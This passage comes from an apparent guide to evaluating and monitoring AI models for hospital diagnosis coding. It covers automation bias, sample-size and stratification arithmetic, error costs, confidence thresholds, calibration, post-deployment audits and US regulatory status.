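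| Coders | Accuracy gain over working alone | Accuracy gain over MSMN | Speed gain over working alone | Speed gain over MSMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 8.65% | 6.66% | 34.15% | 26.02% |
| Intermediate | 3.35% | 3.30% | 37.38% | 33.00% |

MSMN's suggestions seem to have made almost no difference to the intermediate coders' accuracy. Unlike MSMN, MKE-Coder shows evidence from the record beside each code, which may be why it helped more. But MKE-Coder was also more accurate in the team's own tests (74.3% against 68.5%), so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of showing evidence. With two people at each experience level, it also can't establish much about how experience affects the results.

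### When people follow a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output, even when it is wrong. An average gain in accuracy can hide this bias, because correct suggestions may help coders more often than wrong ones mislead them. To measure it, researchers need to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three. They worked on three cases without a model, then six with one. In three of those six, the model was wrong about at least one condition.

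The researchers also tested a common remedy, hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong. About half of the clinicians saw every prediction. For the others, the researchers used the known correct diagnoses to find each wrong prediction and replace it with a message that the model "defers to you". They also hid a few correct predictions, about 11% of the total hidden, to imitate an imperfect filter.

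The table covers only the conditions for which the filter would hide the prediction.

| Measure | No model | Prediction shown | Prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points. Hiding those predictions eliminated the unnecessary treatment they had added, but not the increase in missed treatment. Before starting, the clinicians in this group had to confirm that a hidden prediction was not a judgment about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the visible predictions may have distracted them from the hidden ones.

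Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice accounted for most of this effect. Their rate of missed treatment rose by 13 points when predictions were hidden, compared with 2 points among those who had used one. When shown wrong predictions, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter, had an 18-point drop in accuracy, compared with 10 points for physicians. The study was too small to test these differences formally, and the clinicians with AI experience were also older and more likely to be physicians.

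The experiment was an online survey about treatment, so its percentages do not apply to coding. But coders also make several separate decisions about one patient and may see suggestions for only some of them. Suppose a model shows codes for the pneumonia patient's infection and high blood pressure but withholds a doubtful code for her kidney injury. A coder might assume the list is complete and leave the injury out. Sending the whole record to a coder without suggestions may be safer, because there is no partial list to mislead them. Jabbour and colleagues cite an earlier conservation study in which people saw either all of the model's output or none of it, and deferral did reduce the harm from wrong predictions.

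If less experienced coders respond as the less trained clinicians did, they may benefit most from good suggestions but also be most easily misled by bad ones. Novices in the MKE-Coder test improved more in accuracy than intermediate coders, but You and colleagues don't report results separately for the cases where the model was wrong.

### Showing the evidence

A reviewer can check a suggested code much faster if the screen shows the words that support it. The full records in the study by You and colleagues average about 82,000 words, far more than anyone could read for each patient.

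MKE-Coder breaks each possible code into its parts, such as the cause of the disease and its location in the body. It then looks for sentences that mention those parts, starting in the sections of the record where experienced coders expect to find them, and removes the weakest matches. For a patient with a gonococcal abscess of a gland near the vagina, it found both sentences a coder needs to choose the right code, one describing the abscess and the other reporting the laboratory result that identified the bacteria.

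The intermediate coders judged that nearly half of these sets of evidence fully supported the suggested code, nearly all the rest partly supported it, and only 3.84% gave it no useful support. You and your colleagues say that coders can trust a fully supported code and skip the rest of the record.

That advice is risky, because a sentence can prove that a patient has had a disease without showing that its code belongs on the bill. For the pneumonia patient, a screen could highlight "stomach ulcer" beside K25.9, and a coder who read no further might not notice that the ulcer healed years ago. For a secondary diagnosis, the reviewer needs to see both the words that name the condition and evidence that someone treated, tested or monitored it during the stay.

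The coders in the MKE-Coder test also said that evidence made them trust the system more and tolerate its mistakes more. This makes a tool easier to introduce, but greater trust may also lead coders to check its output less.

### Leaving time to find what is missing

A coder who reviews only the model's suggestions won't add the codes it missed. In the Kaohsiung trial, BioMistral missed 27 of every 100 codes that the coders saved. A reviewer who removed all its wrong suggestions but added nothing would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.73, for an F1 of 0.84. With PubMedGPT-2, the same review would give an F1 of only 0.59.

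*Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a coding screen in Kaohsiung that shows the record beside a checklist of suggested codes, each with the model's confidence, and has a search bar for adding missing codes. A senior coder reviewed 2,632 cases from early 2023 and found that an early version of PubMedGPT-2 had the right principal diagnosis in 76%. In most of those cases, at least one secondary code was wrong or missing. A reviewer who checked less carefully after seeing a correct principal diagnosis would therefore miss many errors, including some that could move the stay to a different payment group.

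Coders have to read the note to find a code the model missed, which limits how much time a hospital can save. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, the long summaries in the Scandinavian trial take little more than a minute to read, so coders who finished in two minutes could have read everything. An average MIMIC-III summary has about 1,600 words, according to You and colleagues, and takes nearly seven minutes. If a hospital raises daily targets until coders have three minutes for such a note, they can check the codes the model listed but can't search the note properly for missing ones.

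Reviewers can use their time better if they know where the model is likely to miss codes. A screen could mark any section left out to fit the model's input limit, so that they read it first. It could also warn them when a listed code, such as the dementia code F02.80, requires another code that is missing.

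## What should be tested before a model codes real records?

A hospital should test a coding model on its own recent records and compare the results with codes that two people assigned without seeing the model's output. A published score can't replace this test, because it reflects another hospital's patients and coding habits. The test has six steps:

1. Decide what the model will do and which errors would rule it out.
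2. Draw a sample of local records.
3. Have two coders code each record independently and a third person settle their differences.
4. Run the model on incoming records without acting on its output.
5. Sort the errors by kind and by consequence.
6. Set the confidence level below which a person still codes the stay.

A hospital that looks at test results before deciding which errors are serious will be tempted to excuse the ones its favourite model makes.

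### Choosing a score that fits the job

*Aligning AI Research with the Needs of Clinical Coding Workflows* (Gan, Rybinski and colleagues, 2025) makes eight recommendations for research on automated coding, most of which also apply to a hospital's own test. One is to stop judging models only on the 50 most frequent codes, a practice in 8 of the 25 studies it lists. Those 50 codes make up 33.92% of code assignments in MIMIC-III, and no hospital stay in that dataset is coded entirely with them. The 800 most frequent codes include every code for only 20.48% of stays.

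They also recommend two measures that hospitals already use for human coders. The exact match rate is the share of stays in which every code is right. The Jaccard score measures the overlap between two lists, so it gives partial credit.

| Measure | Human coders, British studies | Models on Boston records |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 54% in one study of 50 stays; 67.5% on average at one hospital | At most 1.1% for any of six models |
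| Accuracy per code | Median 83.2%, range 50% to 98% | 42% to 47% for PLM-ICD (Jaccard) |

The table exaggerates the gap between people and models. The British studies define accuracy differently, and the Boston answer key includes codes from documents the models never received. But exact match is still the right measure for a model that submits codes on its own, because a person correcting one code must usually read the whole note.

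A model that only suggests codes needs a different test, such as counting how many of the right codes appear among its first ten suggestions. Gan and colleagues recommend more research on suggesting and auditing codes, and they advise including a trial with users when testing a suggestion tool.

In an audit, the model checks a finished list and flags codes that the coder may have missed. Gan and colleagues suggest that a model whose most confident code is right 95% of the time could do this, but most of those codes will already be on the coder's list. Suppose the model's top code is right in 95 of 100 stays, and the coder has already entered 90 of those 95 codes and none of the five wrong ones. The model then flags ten codes, five right and five wrong.

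Two other recommendations concern measures that can make a model look better than it is. PLM-ICD has an AUC above 95% on the Boston records, mostly because almost all codes are wrong for any given patient and are easy to rank low. Its average precision, which depends on how many wrong codes rank above the right ones, is below 70%. Gan and colleagues want researchers to also report the area under the precision-recall curve and, more generally, to use scores that don't depend on a single cut-off. They also want tests to check the order of the codes. A hospital can partly do this by counting how often the model's list leads to a different DRG.

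### Building the answer key

The test sample should include records from every department where the model will be used, all dated after the model's training ended. Each record should contain everything the coders normally read. The hospital also has to exclude any records it used to write the prompt or tune the model.

Competent coders often disagree about the same note, so one person's codes make a weak answer key. A hospital could settle differences as in the audit by Shing and colleagues, where auditors saw both teams' codes for a note side by side and had to write a reason for every code they rejected. The hospital could add the model's codes to the list without identifying their source. The adjudicator could then accept a correct code that both human coders had missed, and would be less likely to favour colleagues over the software.

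### How many records are enough?

To estimate an error rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

cases. If the true rate is around 5% and the hospital wants to know it to within 1 percentage point, n = 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 cases.

The definition of a case depends on the question. If the hospital wants to know how often the model puts a stay in the wrong DRG, each stay is one case. Coders in Taiwan needed 22 minutes per record. At that rate, two coders who each coded all 1,825 stays would spend about 1,340 hours in total. If the hospital accepted a margin of error of 2 percentage points, it would need only 457 stays and about 335 hours.

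When a test measures how often individual codes are wrong, each stay supplies many cases, but they are not independent, because a model that misreads one line can get several codes wrong. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of codes per stay and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same stay. Boston stays average 14.5 codes, so with an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.35. The hospital therefore needs about 4,290 codes from 296 stays, instead of 1,825 codes from 126 stays.

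A perfect result on a small sample doesn't show that a model makes no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, a hospital would still have about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect result on 300 cases therefore can't rule out an error rate near 1%, which would mean 630 miscoded stays a year at a hospital with 63,000 annual stays.

High accuracy per code can also mean low accuracy per stay. If each code has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 14.5 are right is

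0.95^14.5 ≈ 0.48

At 95% accuracy per code, about half of the stays would contain at least one error. For 95% of stays to be coded entirely correctly, accuracy per code would have to reach about 99.6%. Real errors cluster, so somewhat more stays would be free of errors than this calculation suggests. An outpatient visit with 2.3 codes would be entirely correct about 89% of the time at the same 95% accuracy per code, which is one reason to expect automation to work sooner in clinics than on wards. MIMIC has no outpatient visits, and Gan and colleagues call for large public datasets from other kinds of care.

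### Why rare codes need their own sample

The ICD-10 part of MIMIC-IV has 26,098 different codes in 122,316 stays, and only 30.43% of them occur at least ten times. A code that occurs ten times would have about an 86% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,825 stays. A hospital could therefore test a model carefully on a sample that large and learn nothing about how it handles most of the codes.

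The remedy is a stratified sample, which takes a fixed number of records from each of several groups. Yock and colleagues drew their 150 notes this way, then estimated the uncertainty by resampling the notes 10,000 times. The 95% interval for PLM-ICD's F1 was 0.17 to 0.28 on rare codes and 0.63 to 0.68 on common ones. With a gap that large, 150 notes were enough to show that the model is much weaker on rare codes. Choosing between two models that perform similarly on rare codes would take more notes.

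A stratified sample contains too many unusual records, so the hospital has to weight each group by its real share before calculating the overall error rate. For example, suppose common codes make up 85% of the hospital's codes and have a 4% error rate, less common codes make up 12% and have a 15% error rate, and rare codes make up 3% and have a 50% error rate. The overall error rate is 0.85 × 4% + 0.12 × 15% + 0.03 × 50% = 6.7%. A plain average of the three rates would give 23%.

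Rarity is only one way to group records. A hospital may also want extra records from departments that treat difficult cases, or records with diagnoses that often change the payment.

### How an average flatters a model

CODEXA, an AI coding tool for a South Australian public network that serves about 40% of the state's public patients, shows why results by department matter. Its overall F1 is 71%, but this falls to 57.86% when routine dialysis cases are excluded. *A Health Informatics System in the South Australian Public Health Network* also reports scores by type of care.

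| Type of care | F1 |
|---|---|
| Dialysis units | 99.4% to 99.7% |
| Focused specialties such as neurology | 78.7% to 86.9% |
| All episodes except routine dialysis | 57.86% |
| Psychiatric care and patients with several complex illnesses | 24% to 47% |

The model scores best on dialysis sessions, where it saves the least work because the network already codes them automatically. Outside dialysis, it identified the exact main diagnosis in 52.17% of episodes and the exact main procedure in 53.23%. A psychiatric ward that relied on the 71% figure would find the model much less accurate than it expected.

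The published figures also show why a hospital should ask how a vendor calculated a score. CODEXA's stated precision of 64.72% and recall of 55.53% give an F1 of 59.8%, but the article reports 57.86%. The team may have averaged the scores differently, but the article doesn't explain the difference. All but one of its authors own shares in the company that helped develop the tool, and they disclose that outside experts have not yet reviewed the results.

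### Running the model silently

In a silent run, the model codes live records as they arrive, but coders don't see its output and it isn't used for billing. This keeps the coders' answers independent of the model, unlike in the Kaohsiung trial.

A silent run also reveals problems that tests on old records would miss. For example, an operation report may arrive after the model has coded the stay, or the software may cut off more long notes than expected.

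The hospital has to make sure that coders don't use the model's output during the silent run. On the platform that hosts CODEXA, nurses who collected data for an intensive-care registry came to rely on a display that was still a research tool, because it gave them information that the main record system did not. The network found this through its own monitoring, and in 2025 it had to change how it governed the display. Coders with a backlog could start relying on an unapproved coding model in the same way.

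### Sorting the errors by kind

A hospital can't tell what to fix from an error rate alone. The table lists five kinds of error that need different checks. The heart disease and diabetes examples come from Yuan and colleagues, and the others are illustrative.

| Kind of error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent code | J18.95 for pneumonia, although J18.9 has no further digits | A program compares the code with the current list |
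| Near miss | I11.0, hypertensive heart disease with heart failure, for I11.9, the same disease without it | A coder compares neighbouring codes with the note |
| Inactive history coded as current | K25.9 for a stomach ulcer that healed years ago | A coder looks for treatment or monitoring during the stay |
| Missing companion code | F02.80 for dementia without the Parkinson's code | A program flags known pairs and a coder confirms them |
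| Unsupported diagnosis | A diabetes code, because the model mistook a haemoglobin result for haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar | A coder looks for evidence in the record |

Nonexistent codes are easy to catch, but a scoring program can leave them out. The one in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* discards invalid codes before it calculates F1. If a model writes ten codes, of which two don't exist and six are right, its precision is 0.75 with this filter and 0.60 without it. The filtered score is reasonable if the hospital will use the same filter in practice, but it would not reflect a sudden rise in invented codes, so the hospital should count those separately.

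Yuan and colleagues measured near misses by relaxing the definition of a match. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.430 when only the exact code counted. This rose to 0.496 when they accepted codes that matched one level higher in the classification, and to 0.538 at two levels. Most of the near misses were errors at the end of the code, such as the wrong side of the body. But a near miss isn't always a small error. I11.0 and I11.9 are adjacent codes for hypertensive heart disease, and only I11.0 means the patient also has heart failure.

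Models code some unsupported diagnoses because they miss a negation. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) gives the example of a model assigning the code for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, when the scan report found no evidence of one. Yuan and colleagues also found that models coded symptoms that a listed diagnosis already explained. One model added a code for difficulty walking, which the patient's displaced spinal disc had caused.

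Sorting errors by type helps only if each type leads to a different fix. Ghaffari and colleagues found that 68.2% of their system's mismatches were extra codes, missed codes, codes of the wrong type or codes with the wrong level of detail. To reduce extra codes, they required stronger evidence. To catch missed codes, they widened the system's search, and to correct errors of detail, they added checks on the side of the body and on whether the illness was acute. A hospital that knew only its model's F1 score might tighten the evidence rules when the problem was missed codes, and make the model worse.

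### Weighing the errors by consequence

In *Exploring the Consistency, Quality and Challenges in Manual and Automated Coding* (2023), people and a program coded diagnoses in outpatient letters using SNOMED CT, a detailed vocabulary of clinical terms. The program's codes matched the answer key exactly in 61% of cases, and the people's in 78%. Reviewers then judged 88% of the program's codes and 98% of the people's to be good enough to use.

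Both scores improved, and the gap between them narrowed from 17 points to 10. But 12% of the program's codes were unacceptable, six times the human rate of 2%. Counting every mismatch as an error lowered the program's score, but it also understated how much more often the program made serious mistakes than people did.

*Hybrid-Code v2* grades errors as critical, major or minor. The paper's system made seven errors and GPT-4 made ten, but two were critical in each case. These counts are too small to rank the systems, but they show that a system can make fewer errors overall without making fewer critical ones.

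A hospital can go further and give each kind of error a cost. If the model makes n_k errors of kind k in N stays, and each costs c_k, then

cost per stay = (Σ_k n_k × c_k) / N

The costs and counts below are invented, for two models tested on the same 500 stays.

| Error | Cost of each | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent code | $2 | 60 | 5 |
| Near miss with the same payment | $10 | 120 | 60 |
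| Missing companion code | $15 | 50 | 45 |
| Old illness coded as current, same payment | $40 | 30 | 40 |
| Unsupported diagnosis that changes the DRG | $3,000 | 4 | 15 |
| **Total errors** | | **264** | **165** |
| **Cost per stay** | | **$30.54** | **$95.77** |

Model B makes 99 fewer errors, but its errors cost three times as much in total. Nearly all of the extra cost comes from 11 stays assigned the wrong DRG.

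The hospital should count an overpayment as a cost, even though it receives the money. If it subtracted overpayments from underpayments, a model that made many large errors in both directions could appear to cost nothing. Some harms can't sensibly be given a monetary value. For false diagnoses that could affect a patient's treatment, a fixed limit is better, such as no more than one in 1,000 stays.

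### Letting the model code only some stays

Selective automation needs a rule for choosing which stays the model codes alone, usually a confidence threshold. Gan and colleagues recommend research on which cases to automate, instead of trying to automate everything. Simple rules won't find many suitable cases, because only about 1% of the ICD-10 stays in MIMIC-IV involve a single three-character diagnosis category, and more than half involve at least six.

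Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives formulas for the two quantities that a threshold controls. If c(x) is the model's confidence in case x and t is the threshold, then coverage is the share of cases that the model handles alone:

coverage(t) = P(c(x) ≥ t)

Doku also defines the accuracy on those cases. Selective risk is the reverse, the share of them that the model gets wrong:

risk(t) = P(wrong | c(x) ≥ t)

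Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 stays and defines "wrong" as an error that costs money.

| Model's confidence | Stays | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 8 | 2% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 100 | 6 | 6% |
| Below 0.90 | 500 | 150 | 30% |

At a threshold of 0.95, coverage is 40% and selective risk is 2%. Lowering the threshold to 0.90 raises coverage to 50% and selective risk to 2.8% (14 in 500).

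Raising the confidence threshold reduces risk only if the model is more often right when it is more confident. Doku proves that accuracy on the cases the model keeps never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, no confidence band is more accurate than the cases above that band. If the middle row of the table had an error rate of 1%, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would send cases the model codes well to coders and leave it with a higher error rate on the rest. Doku advises checking this condition on held-out data before deployment.

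The confidence score also has to apply to the decision the hospital is automating. PLM-ICD gives a probability for each code, but the hospital needs to know whether the whole stay is safe to bill. One design Gan and colleagues propose, automating only the high-confidence codes within a stay, would avoid this problem. But it would leave coders with partial lists, and clinicians missed more conditions when they worked from partial lists.

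A language model that writes out a list of codes doesn't automatically provide a usable confidence score. One option is to run it several times and measure how often the answers agree. Yock and colleagues also found that correct codes tended to turn up earlier in their agents' searches than wrong ones. The difference was consistent across models but small, so search order could contribute to a confidence score but couldn't serve as one alone.

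### Why confidence must be checked locally

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

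Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) compares several "decision models", which give a probability for each listed answer instead of writing text. Their calibration errors range from 2.0% to 8.0% on a general benchmark. These figures are weak evidence of calibration on one hospital's codes, where a model may be overconfident even if it is well calibrated elsewhere.

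A model can also be well calibrated on average but badly overconfident on rare codes. Suppose a bin holds 900 predictions of common codes, with average confidence of 95% and accuracy of 96%, and 100 predictions of rare codes, with average confidence of 90% and accuracy of 50%. Overall confidence is 94.5% and overall accuracy is 91.4%, a gap of only 3.1 points, but the gap for rare codes is 40 points.

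*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) found this pattern in models that predict 25 conditions from intensive-care records and chest X-rays at the Boston hospital. The main model had an average calibration error of about 2%. Its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.705 when it set aside its least confident predictions, which should have raised the AUC. The model often had low confidence in correct predictions and high confidence in wrong ones, especially for less common conditions.

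A standard correction that rescales all the confidence scores together did not change the 0.705. Giving rare conditions more weight during training raised it to 0.764, even though the average calibration error more than doubled, to 4.88%. A hospital that chose between the two versions by average calibration would have picked the worse one for selective automation. The study didn't involve billing codes or clinical notes, but coding has far more rare categories than the study's 25 conditions, so the problem could easily be worse there.

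Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to build a short list of possible answers for each new case, and is designed to guarantee that the list contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, explain that a model can meet a 90% target even if its lists include the right answer for 96% of common cases and under 1% of rare ones. Setting a separate cut-off for each class raised the rare class's rate by an average of 61.7 percentage points across 15 datasets. However, these datasets had only two classes each, and a hospital that has seen a code only three times can't set a reliable cut-off for it.

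The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the ones used to set it. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that when the patients or the data change, such guarantees are weaker than they appear. The hospital's own records are therefore the only safe basis for a threshold.

Two older methods for coding short Chinese diagnoses show that a threshold taken from another system is of little use. In *A hierarchical method to automatically encode Chinese diagnoses through semantic similarity estimation*, a threshold of 0.875 let the program code 79.44% of diagnoses with an F-score of 97.43%. In *Automatic ICD-10 coding algorithm using an improved longest common subsequence*, a threshold of 0.803 let the program code a similar share, 82.4%, but with an F-score of only 80.0%. Both teams concluded that nobody needed to check the codes above the threshold.

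### Where to set the threshold

Many coding models accept any code with a probability above 0.5, or above whatever cut-off gives the best F1. Gan and colleagues object that a single cut-off ignores differences in the cost of errors. In the standard formula that Singh and colleagues give, a model should accept a code if its probability is above

cost of a wrong code / (cost of a wrong code + cost of a missed code)

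For example, if an unnecessary suggestion wastes 10 cents of a coder's time and a missed code costs $5, the model should suggest any code with a probability above 2%. If the model bills without a coder's review, and a false anaemia code costs $500 while a missed one costs $100, it should assign the code only when the probability is above 83%.

The choice between model and human coder needs one more term, because people make mistakes too. Singh and colleagues put the expected cost of sending a case to a person at the cost of the review plus the human error rate times the cost of an error. Automation is cheaper if

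p × C_error < C_review + h × C_error

where p is the chance that the model is wrong and h is the chance that the reviewer is. As an illustration, suppose an error costs $500, a review costs $8 and reviewers are wrong 2% of the time. Review then costs $8 + 0.02 × $500 = $18 per stay. Automation costs less only if p × $500 is below $18, so p has to be below 3.6%.

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives p < h + C_review / C_error. The limit rises to 18% if an error costs $50 and falls to 2.16% if it costs $5,000, but it never falls below the human error rate, h.

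The limit applies to each stay, not to the average of all automated stays. In the table of 1,000 stays, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 leaves the average risk at 2.8%, below the limit of 3.6%. But the 100 added stays have an error rate of 6%. Automating them would cost $3,000 in errors, while reviewing them would cost $1,800.

Even the top group may exceed the limit, because eight errors in 400 stays are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The hospital would need a larger test before it let the model bill those stays on its own.

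The human error rate is the hardest number to obtain. It has to come from the stays the model would pass on to reviewers, which are probably harder than average, and it should count only errors as costly as those in the formula. If reviewers were wrong in 10% of those stays instead of 2%, the limit would rise from 3.6% to 11.6%. A hospital that guessed its coders' error rate could therefore accept about three times as much risk from automation as it should, or pay for reviews that cost more than the errors they prevent.

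## What should be watched after deployment, and what do the rules require?

A hospital that uses a coding model should rerun a fixed test whenever the model or the code list changes. It should also have people recode a random sample of stays every month, including stays that nobody reviewed. As of late 2026, American law requires neither check, and European law probably doesn't either. The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States but not billing software, and the EU's AI Act probably doesn't class such software as high-risk. American law instead regulates the codes that hospitals submit, through penalties for false claims and audits that can start more than three years after a patient's visit.

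### What changes around the model

| Change | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New codes and guidelines | Codes that fail a check against the current list; new codes that coders use and the model never does | Load the new edition, update the answer key and retest before it takes effect |
| New note template or AI-written notes | A jump in note length, in notes cut off at the input limit, or in codes per stay | Have people code a sample of the new notes before the model bills from them |
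| Different patients | A shift in each department's share of stays, or in the model's confidence | Recalculate the error rate with the new shares; send unfamiliar kinds of stay to coders |
| New model version | A new version number in the logs, or new answers to old notes | Keep the old version until the new one passes the fixed test |

The October 2026 update added 190 diagnosis codes, deleted 30 and revised four, according to ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*. The previous update was larger, with 487 new codes, as AHA Central Office's *What Is in the AHA’s Coding Clinic Fourth Quarter 2025 Release* (2025) reports. Physicians Practice (2026) warns that there is no grace period, so insurers can deny claims with deleted codes from the first day. For example, three codes that require a side have replaced the code that most clinics used for the most common cause of heel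 pain, but a model trained before the change will keep producing the old code.

A program that checks codes against the current list will catch that error. It won't detect that a model never uses a new code, or that a change in the guidelines has made a valid code wrong for a particular patient. Guidelines may also come out after the codes they cover, as Murphy noted of the new diagnosis codes in *New 2027 ICD-10 codes are out (effective Oct. 1)*. A hospital that updates its model as soon as the list appears may have to test it again a few weeks later.

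Payment software can also change between the annual October updates. CMS had its contractors install a new version of the DRG grouper for patients discharged on or after April 1, 2026. A hospital that uses the grouper to calculate how its model's errors affect payment needs the version that matches each discharge date.

A change in the mix of patients can raise the error rate even if the model codes each kind of stay as well as before. Suppose it miscodes 2% of routine stays and 15% of complex ones. If complex stays rise from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall error rate rises from 4.6% to 7.2%. Retraining may not be necessary, but the hospital will need more coders for the complex stays.

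The hospital can detect an unannounced update to a rented model by submitting the same few dozen old notes every day and counting how many answers change. A language model's answers vary a little from run to run, so the hospital should first measure the normal variation over a week or two.

### A fixed test for every new version

The hospital can start with the sample it built before deployment as its fixed test set. Because the notes stay the same, any change in the answers comes from the model, the prompt or the reference books. The hospital should keep these notes away from the vendor and anyone who writes prompts. A coder has to replace deleted codes in the answer key every year.

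Two versions of a model can have similar total scores but make many of their errors on different stays. Suppose the old version puts 20 of 400 stays in the wrong DRG and the new one 22, but only eight stays are wrong in both. The new version has then corrected 12 errors and introduced 14. Someone should review the 14 new errors, because they may all come from one ward or all raise the payment.

The stays on which the two versions differ also show whether the overall change is likely to be more than chance. If the versions were equally accurate, each of these 26 stays would be equally likely to favor either one, so a split of 14 to 12 is weak evidence of a difference. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

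The hospital should add recent notes to the test set every few months, because problems with a new template won't show up in old notes. It should report results on the recent notes separately so that it can still compare versions on the original set.

### An audit that includes stays nobody read

For the monthly audit, a program randomly selects stays that have already been billed, and a coder recodes each one without seeing the submitted codes. A second coder settles the differences. At 22 minutes per record, the first reading of 200 stays takes about 73 hours.

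The sample has to include stays that the model coded without a coder's review. If the hospital checks only the stays that coders already review, it learns nothing about errors in the other bills. It could draw 100 stays from each group and report the two error rates separately, because the rate for unreviewed stays determines whether the model should keep coding without review.

### Why overrides and denials mislead

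The override rate is the share of the model's suggestions that coders reject. It takes no extra work to collect, but it depends on both the model's errors and the coders' attention. Suppose coders see 1,000 suggestions each month. In January, 100 are wrong and the coders remove 80 of them. In June, 160 are wrong, but the coders have grown used to the tool and again remove 80. The override rate is 8% in both months, but the errors left on the bills have risen from 20 to 80.

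A falling override rate can mean that the model has improved or that coders have stopped checking its suggestions. To find out which, the hospital can plant wrong suggestions in practice cases and measure how many the coders catch. A sudden rise in overrides is still worth investigating, and so is a coder who almost never rejects a suggestion. But hospital stays that the model codes without a human coder have no override rate.

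Claim denials have a different bias. An insurer has a reason to challenge a code that raises its bill, but no reason to point out a code the hospital forgot. The denial rate can also rise just because an insurer has changed its rules.

Medicare's own checks cover only some of the errors. Acentra Health describes reviews that start when a hospital resubmits a paid claim under a higher-paying DRG, so a false complication on the original bill wouldn't trigger one. Another contractor selects particular DRGs for review, and CGS Medicare's *TPE* (2025) lists psychoses, kidney and urinary tract infections, and heart failure with a major complication. A hospital could overbill for pneumonia for years without either review finding it.

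### A control limit for one code

Changes in code frequency can reveal problems that coders and insurers miss. A control chart separates an unusual month from ordinary variation. If a share p of stays normally has a certain code, and there are n stays in a month, the usual limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For example, suppose a maternity unit has 500 stays a month, and 8% of stays had the anaemia code D62 before the hospital bought its coding tool. The standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 500) = 0.0121, so limits set three standard errors from 8% are 4.4% and 11.6%. In an ordinary month, between 22 and 58 stays should have the code. If 61 have it, someone should investigate.

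The baseline must come from before deployment, because a baseline from the tool's first months would include any excess codes it had already added.

These limits are wide enough to miss a gradual change. If the true rate rose from 8% to 10%, a single month's rate would have only about a 10% chance of crossing the upper limit. Combining three months (1,500 stays) lowers the limit to 10.1% and raises the chance to about 45%. The hospital can use a monthly chart to catch sudden failures and a quarterly chart to catch slow drift.

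More charts also mean more false alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, each chart gives a false alarm in roughly 0.3% of periods, so 200 monthly charts would produce about one every two months. The hospital should start with codes that change payment. It should also combine rare codes into families, because for a code that appears in one stay in 1,000, the lower limit is below zero and the chart could never show that the model had stopped assigning it.

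An alarm doesn't show whether the extra codes are wrong. The next step is to compare the diagnosis with the treatment given, as Blue Cross did with anaemia and transfusions. A hospital can do this better than an insurer because it also has records of iron, repeat blood tests and doctors' notes. If anaemia codes rise by half but none of these records change, coders should read the charts. For acute kidney injury, they could look for repeat creatinine tests, fluids or changes to drug doses.

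### When to pause the tool

A hospital should write its stopping rules before it has a reason to stop. It should at least suspend billing without review in these cases:

- The model, prompt or code edition has changed and nobody has rerun the fixed test.
- The audit shows an error rate clearly above the limit that the hospital set before deployment.
- False diagnoses that could affect treatment exceed their own, much lower limit.
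- A code that raises payment has crossed its control limit and nobody can explain why within a few days.

The error rate is "clearly above" the limit when the whole range of plausible true rates lies above it. Suppose the limit is 3.6%, and an audit of 200 automated stays finds nine errors, or 4.5%. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2.4% to 8.3%, so the hospital should audit more stays. If the first audit had found 15 errors, the range would be about 4.6% to 12%, and the hospital should stop using the tool.

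The pause can cover one department or one family of codes. It works only if coders are available to take over, which is a reason not to cut coding staff to the number needed in the tool's best month. The hospital also has to recheck bills sent since the last satisfactory audit, because keeping overpayments can itself break the law.

### Why coding software is not a medical device in the US

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, American law excludes software for the "administrative support of a health care facility" from the definition of a medical device, and this exclusion covers claims and billing information. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes apps that "determine billing codes like ICD-9". The FDA doesn't regulate the products on that list, so a vendor doesn't need FDA approval to sell a model that only assigns billing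 codes.

The billing exclusion depends on what the software is for. Bass, Berry & Sims (2026), a law firm, points out that one product can combine device and non-device functions, and that an update can turn an exempt product into a regulated one. If a coding tool begins to suggest diagnoses to the doctor while the patient is still in hospital, its vendor cannot rely on the exclusion for that function.

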